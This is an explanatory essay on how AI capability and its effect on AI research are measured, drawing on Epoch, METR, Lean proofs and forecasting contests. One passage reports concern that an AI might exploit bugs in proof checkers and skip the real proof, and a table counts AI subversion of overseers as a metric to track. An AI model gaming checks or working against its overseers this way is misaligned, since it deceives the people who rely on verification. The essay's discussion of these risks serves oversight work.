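A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range, while a shallow one covers a wider range less precisely.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Suppose an old model and a middle one took an easy test, and the middle one and a new model took a hard test. Epoch can use the middle model's two scores to estimate how much harder the second test is. It can then compare the old model with the new one even though they never took the same test, and real data has many such links.

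The size of a point is a convention that Epoch sets by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale with the freezing and boiling points of water. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end only shows that the test was far too hard or too easy.

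The index ranks models well, including models released years apart. It uses no information about release dates, developers or compute, so a model can't rank higher just because it is new or expensive. But the data includes no human test takers, so the index doesn't show where the human level is. A model could lead it by a wide margin and still be worse than a good professional. A single number also hides differences between models, such as the 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work.

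### Does a point always mean the same amount?

People also use these numbers to say how fast AI is improving, which is harder to justify than using them to rank systems. It requires an interval scale, on which each step stands for the same amount. Degrees of temperature form an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race only give an order, because the winner may be a minute ahead of the second runner and the second only a moment ahead of the third.

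There is a good case that AI capability has no interval scale. Imagine three models, released a year apart, that take the same test:

| Model | Score | Position on a logistic scale | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Second | 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 |
| Third | 94% | 2.77 | 16 to 1 |

The score rose by 30 points and then by only 14, so on a plot of scores, progress looks as if it is slowing sharply. On the logistic scale, the two steps are equal and progress looks steady. The odds quadrupled each year, which is exponential growth. All three descriptions are correct, and there is no reason in the test results to prefer one of them.

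The ECI uses the logistic scale, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, except that it may be shifted or stretched. If Epoch dropped that assumption, the data would still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Time horizons may not avoid this problem. Hours are real units with a real zero, but an hour of task length need not be a fixed amount of capability. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, the 426 minutes between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, which sounds more reasonable, but on that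 scale the exponential trend in time horizons becomes a straight line.

The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student might do one exercise in a minute and need a month for another, but few teachers would call the second 43,000 times as hard. If time does grow this way, a steady improvement in ability would show up as exponential growth in the time horizon. Fithian also found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which suggests that equal steps on METR's scale are not equal steps in ability.

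### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looked for a change in the pace of AI progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results not used in the fitting.

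Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. Two straight lines described the acceleration best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon first, so that steady exponential growth would count as a straight line rather than as acceleration. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Benchmarks in these subjects became more common at about the time reasoning models appeared, and the newer ones tend to have steeper slopes. METR's task set similarly combines very short software tasks with longer projects. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress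 will seem to speed up once models reach them.

WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so the lack of acceleration there fits this explanation. It also fits Epoch's explanation that developers had not been training models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

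There is strong evidence for the jump itself, because reasoning models beat the other models of their time on the same questions, and that comparison needs only a ranking. The figure of two to three times depends on the scale, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically. Dependence on the scale also weakens claims that AI has stalled because scores on an old test rose only from 96% to 97%, or that it is exploding because a time horizon doubled.

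### Grading work that is better than your own

Every benchmark in the index needs an answer key or a scoring rule, usually written by people. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this stops working when a system is far better than the best people.

Manheim's example starts in 1970, when the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster. Asking grandmasters to grade its moves would have been a sensible test then and for decades afterwards. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Ten years later, grandmasters could have marked an engine down for moves that were better than their own.

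Medicine has the same problem without a final score to settle it. Suppose that 50 patients in a set of scans have cancer, and the answer key is the opinion of a panel of radiologists who found 40 of them. A system that finds all 50 will appear to raise ten false alarms and will score lower than one that copies the panel. The ten patients will probably fall ill later, so a hospital could discover the mistake, but only if someone goes back to check. Mistakes in judging a system's treatment advice are harder to discover. If it recommends a drug that doctors consider wrong for the patient, they will reject the advice and never learn whether the drug would have worked.

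A system can also be superhuman in ways that its normal use doesn't reveal. Manheim notes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than people, but they obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

The argument is right about answer keys but doesn't apply everywhere, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. TheoPhysEval corrected several of its own solutions after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them, which was possible because physicists could go through the calculations again. Manheim makes a similar exception for mathematics, where a system might rigorously prove things that people cannot. In practice, evaluators need to know which kinds of work can be checked by an examiner less capable than the system.

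### Head-to-head contests

Chess players solved the problem by letting the programs play each other. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player with a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score E is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76. A player who scores more than predicted gains points and the opponent loses them. This is Epoch's formula with an opponent in place of a benchmark and a different unit, so it can rank players who have never met, and nobody needs to understand their moves. Manheim points out that such contests showed that engines became vastly better than the best people only about a decade after Deep Blue's win, which grandmasters could not have judged from their own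 games.

A contest gives little information when one side always wins. If an engine beats a grandmaster in all of 100 games, it is probably at least 600 rating points stronger, but the result sets no upper limit. A more precise estimate requires opponents closer to the engine's level, and those will be other engines. The strongest engines draw with each other so often that organisers start games from lopsided positions to make a win more likely.

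Unlike chess, most work has no rules that decide who won. Developers can still rate chatbots with the same arithmetic as chess players, by having people compare two answers and vote for the better one. But a voter who can't tell a good legal argument from a merely confident one will reward confidence. Elo also measures only how often a player wins, so going from 50% to 76% against the same opponent doesn't mean a player has become 50% better at chess.

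### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematics allows a stricter test. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". In practice a computer does the checking, and most recent formal proofs use a language called Lean. The program checks each step by applying fixed rules, which takes no mathematical talent, so it can verify a proof that no living person could have found.

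Lean can only verify the statement that somebody wrote down. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. In this version, a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false.

A formal proof shows that a statement is true, but the statement may not be the one that was meant to be proved. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it belongs to, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The risk of proving the wrong statement grows with the number of definitions it relies on. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics,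 relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones.

Programs that check proofs can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner hadn't seen any model try this without being told to. As a precaution, he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

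### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checker soon had a use. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

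The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's exactly. Several checkers also accepted the proof, including con-leche and another that has been formally proved correct. These checkers used an exported copy that could not run any code, so the proof's own files could not tamper with the check.

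Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a proof could otherwise use an extra one that assumes the result. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the same company, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can rerun.

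These checks establish that the theorem is true, but not who had which idea. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. Alpöge had a plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including a chain of constructions whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study.

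Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who worked with the model for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account shows that he guided the work, but not that Claude needed his guidance. Testing that would require giving Claude the same problem without a guide, or with a less gifted one, and comparing the results. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, although he gives himself a substantial share of the credit.

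The result is still the best available substitute for the contest in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform a whole research field over ten years. Number theorists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, adds that people had named it in advance as a warning sign. This makes it harder to suspect, as one could with earlier results, that AI had simply found the famous problems that happened to suit it.

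How far the ability extends is an open question. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also considers the opposite one, that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof doesn't settle which is right, because it makes it much more likely that AI can reach superhuman results where a computer can check each step but is weak evidence about work without such a check. It also doesn't show that the model writes mathematics well. Four days after the release, Williams found the proof too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

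### Predictions scored by events

A forecast doesn't need an expert grader, because in time the event either happens or doesn't, so even a forecaster better than every living person can be scored fairly. But the score has to be compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions, because only those show how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that being right every time is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

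The forecasting site Metaculus makes this comparison every season between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals:

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
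| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave the right answer about 22% more probability, for instance 61% against the bots' 50%. A gap of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13% against 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time.

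So the summer's result is a tie, which doesn't show that the bots have caught up with the best individuals. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The result also depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging whatever AI systems are available would still lose clearly.

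Other evidence puts the best systems close to the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote in August that AI forecasters were close to human performance, a year after writing that they could not compete with the best people. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, so some caution is warranted. But at the time AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and in September they finished first and second.

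Showing that a system is clearly better than people at forecasting will take many questions, because luck strongly affects the result of each one. If every event has a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% each time, and a good one might say 65%. On Metaculus's scale, the perfect forecaster would lead by only 0.56 points per question on average, while the gap on a single question would typically vary by about 10 points. It would take around 1,400 questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Randomness also limits how well anyone can forecast, since nobody can do better than 50% on a fair coin. A contest that ends after a few months also can't include questions about the next decade.

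### Results that hold up in use

Hurricanes are unusually good for testing forecasts because satellites can measure each storm's track, all the models predict the same storm, and the outcome is known within days. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. By early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the tracks of the 2026 season's storms better than any other publicly available model, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the centre's official track forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched its forecasts of storm strength.

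The center's forecasters already use the DeepMind model, among others, so they had its predictions when they made their own, and on average they still did slightly worse than if they had copied it. This is close to the case Manheim worries about, in which experts overrule a system that is more accurate than they are. Here the forecasters can find out whether they were wrong to depart from the model, because they can see where the storm comes ashore.

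*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes one such case. In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The hurricane made landfall near Destin, in the Panhandle. Any model will sometimes be lucky on a single storm, so averages over a season are much better evidence. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a practical benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

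The model only forecasts weather, so it belongs with Stockfish among the narrow systems. The method of testing it is more widely useful. A hospital could settle Manheim's question about treatment by randomly assigning patients to the system's plan or the doctors' plan and comparing how many recover. But an ethics committee would have to approve giving patients a treatment that their doctors think is wrong, and the better the system is, the more of its advice may look wrong to doctors. Weather forecasting avoids this problem because forecasters can test a strange prediction without acting on it.

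### Strategy, judgement and long plans

Some of the abilities that matter most in a superintelligence cannot be checked in any of these ways. A government that asks an AI system how to handle a rival power over twenty years can follow only one plan. If things go well, the plan may have been good or the rival may have been weak, and nobody can run the twenty years again with a different adviser. People may not even agree on what a good outcome would have been.

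There are more companies than governments, so a comparison is at least conceivable. Suppose that 60% of firms following an AI system's ten-year plan succeed, compared with 50% of those following a good human plan. That difference would be worth a great deal to investors. But researchers would need nearly 400 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and the system would be ten years out of date by the time the results came in.

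Testers can get results sooner with war games and business simulations, which produce a winner in an afternoon. But winning a simulation may not show that a system would succeed in the real world. The system might exploit a rule that the designers got wrong, and the designers of a simulated war have to guess how real governments would behave. Testers can also break a plan into predictions that can be checked within months, such as whether a competitor will cut its prices. A good record on these would be real evidence of judgement, but it wouldn't show whether the system can decide which questions to ask, as a strategist must, because contestants in a forecasting contest are given the questions.

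That leaves expert opinion, which Epoch and METR used to grade research plans and evaluation designs. It works while the systems are clearly worse than the experts, as they still are on those tasks. But if a model one day produces a plan that seems odd to every expert who reads it, we won't be able to tell from their low marks whether the plan is bad or better than anything they would have thought of.

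## Measuring the effect of AI on research, work and the economy

Effects in the world are another source of evidence about an AI system's capability, and they don't require a grader as clever as the system. For example, a company can follow an AI system's plan that its own experts don't understand and see whether sales go up. But these effects measure the system's influence, which depends on how many people use it and what they let it do, as well as on its capability.

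If an assistant that only tidies up emails saves a billion people one minute each per week, it saves about 17 million hours a week, equal to the working hours of more than 400,000 people. A far stronger model may have no effect that an outsider would notice if only a few hundred engineers can use it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a laboratory can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

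Influence still provides some evidence of capability. If people get more done with a system than without it, the system must be able to do something useful, though its abilities may be limited, as with the spreadsheets that changed office work. A lack of influence is weaker evidence of low capability, because a capable system may be new, expensive or unreleased. Capability tests can also help predict where effects should appear first. Systems have so far scored best on work that a computer can check, which includes much of AI research.

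### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI's effect on AI research can lead to more capable models, because a model that speeds up its developers' work brings the next model sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure this effect at one company. METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

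METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that until now such details have come mainly from the AI companies.

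METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For an unreleased model, METR could use the date most employees got access in place of a release date, which puts the model on the same timeline as the public ones.

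| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. As the last section explained, capability indices rank models well, but a ratio between two speeds also depends on the distances between models.

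The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To explain the lower figure for all developers, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

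The earlier period is also a questionable baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of it, which makes any later pace look faster. The company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, roughly in the middle of the period. Epoch AI had found that reasoning models improve faster than others, so the baseline averages a slow trend with a fast one. Some of the later increase may reflect a full year of the fast trend.

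### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.2 times the old one. If progress actually runs at 1.4 times the old pace, AI contributes only 0.32 at the same share.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led people to try far more of them. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause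 by October 2026.

METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, though staff described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks along with forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures.

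Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was taking out confidential details that could help its competitors go faster. That is plausible, since a method that makes training cheaper is worth a great deal to a rival. But the public is left with a benchmark trend that has several possible explanations, and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence favours one of them. That assurance deserves weight because METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where they depended on redacted material. But METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A second outside team with the same access would help more than another analysis of the public scores.

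### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI, rather than more compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

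Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall factor was already above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

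In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks the evidence shows that the company already has.

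The public evidence supports little more than "plausible". The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The two ratios also have different denominators, since the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's main estimate uses an average that includes a slow period. The policy's ratio could therefore be lower than 1.9. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, which would make the true baseline slower and the ratio higher.

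The other evidence behind these judgements has grown weaker as the models have improved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, which leaves the company's "low" risk rating with less support. Anthropic's February report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) found weak in a May review because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

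### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's own figures for the effect of AI are much larger than METR's estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. For the third quarter, the company put the figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* (2026). In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

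These numbers measure different things. Code output can rise because engineers solve more problems, or because a program writes longer code and more tests than anyone needs. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 within a quarter is another reason for caution, even allowing for the different baselines, because nothing in METR's estimate suggests that research sped up fivefold over the summer.

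Results on fixed tasks are more informative about capability. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But speeding up training code is only part of Anthropic's work. In September, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

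Google DeepMind gave a different account. In October, it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

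The October statement was probably about a measured trend, and the November one about how people at the company now work. Both can be true if AI does much of the work but has not yet changed the trend. The index is the better evidence for the pace of progress. A great deal may also have changed in a few weeks, but that is less likely. The two companies may also differ, which would fit METR's estimate being lower when it included other developers' models.

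### Amdahl's law

One reason for the gap between 45 and 2 is that writing code is only part of research. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up for the whole job is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten hours, five of them coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour, but the other work still takes five hours, so the whole project takes 5.5 hours and is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so it could be at most twice as fast.

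| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If coding is half the work and AI has already made it much faster, speeding it up further saves almost no time overall. Extending AI's help to more of the work saves much more, so an assessor should watch for the first signs that AI is taking over choosing experiments or interpreting results.

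The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If researchers spent half their time coding and had to keep code and other work in fixed proportion, they could at most double their code output. Code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, so either people now use code in place of other work, or much of the new code is worth little.

Economists often allow for such shifts with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. With equal weights:

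research output = √(code × other work)

If researchers produce eight times as much code and their other work doesn't change, their output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and output grows by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also for things nobody needed, that factor falls to 1.5. An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that researchers are anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times as productive. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people or another model remove useless lines from samples of old and new code, then comparing what is left.

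### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, which need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI let employees do everything four times as fast, from meetings to writing, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relation held at higher speeds, researchers would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

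Cotra arrives at an even higher figure. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and compute is not growing faster than before, so all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. At the growth rates from the section on computing power, effective compute rises 11.25-fold a year (3.75 from compute times 3 from algorithms). Doubling that pace means a 127-fold rise (11.25 squared). If compute still contributes a factor of 3.75, algorithms have to improve 34-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

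If progress depends equally on compute for experiments and researchers' labour, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months the speed-up has to be larger, perhaps 10 times. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

The agreement does not confirm much. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on a chain of assumptions, most importantly that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, labour would need to be only 2.8 to 5.2 times as fast to produce the same gain in methods. Under any reasonable weights, if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more than twofold.

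### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop behind this acceleration is far too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified version of the loop, an improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement that is a fraction f as large, which helps them make another, f² as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − f) times the original improvement. If f is 0.1 or 0.2, which is roughly what "five to ten times" too weak would mean here, the loop adds between 11% and 25% to the original improvement. If f reaches 1, every improvement leads to another of the same size, and progress continues without an outside push.

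Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since weakened that claim, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last, which supports Naam on diminishing returns.

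Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, makes the opposing argument that AI research resembles mathematics. In both, models can check answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The comparison works for tasks such as speeding up training code, but less well for deciding what to put into the next large training run, because those decisions take months to test.

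A doubled pace of research could mean either that AI has given research a single push or that its gains compound. After a single push, progress should settle at about twice the old rate. If the gains compound, the rate should keep rising with each model, and a few more measurements like METR's would show the increase. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, but a lasting change doesn't imply that the rate will keep rising.

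### Measures that companies could publish

Much of this argument is about data that companies have and others don't. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures that would fill some of the gaps, including these:

| Measure | What it would track |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do the work, in safety as well as capability research |
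| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much difference AI makes under controlled conditions |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think AI makes them |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Where people rely on AI when a mistake would be costly |
| Researchers' time | Which activities still take up people's days |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many faults in AI's work people missed |
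| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems work against the people in charge |
| Headcount | Whether the company needs fewer researchers |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to each kind of work |
| Capital share of spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together because each is easy to misread alone. For example, headcount can rise because a company is rich, even as AI takes over more of the work. But if AI makes more of the important decisions while reviewers find more faults in its output, that is reason to worry whatever the productivity figures are. They suggest reporting sensitive numbers to governments confidentially, and perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

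METR's work at Anthropic shows that measuring these effects is far from routine. METR obtained benchmark scores, headcount and survey data. It also planned to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Randomised trials are the best safeguard against people misjudging how AI affects their own work, and METR ran a well-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

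Those tools are long out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

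The first trial is still useful for judging self-reports. The developers thought a task took 80% of the usual time with AI when it took 119%, so they overrated the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.5. The same factor would reduce the figure of 12 times from Anthropic's Slack polls to 8. Nobody knows whether it applies to Anthropic's staff, who have far better models and far more practice, but their estimates may also be too high.

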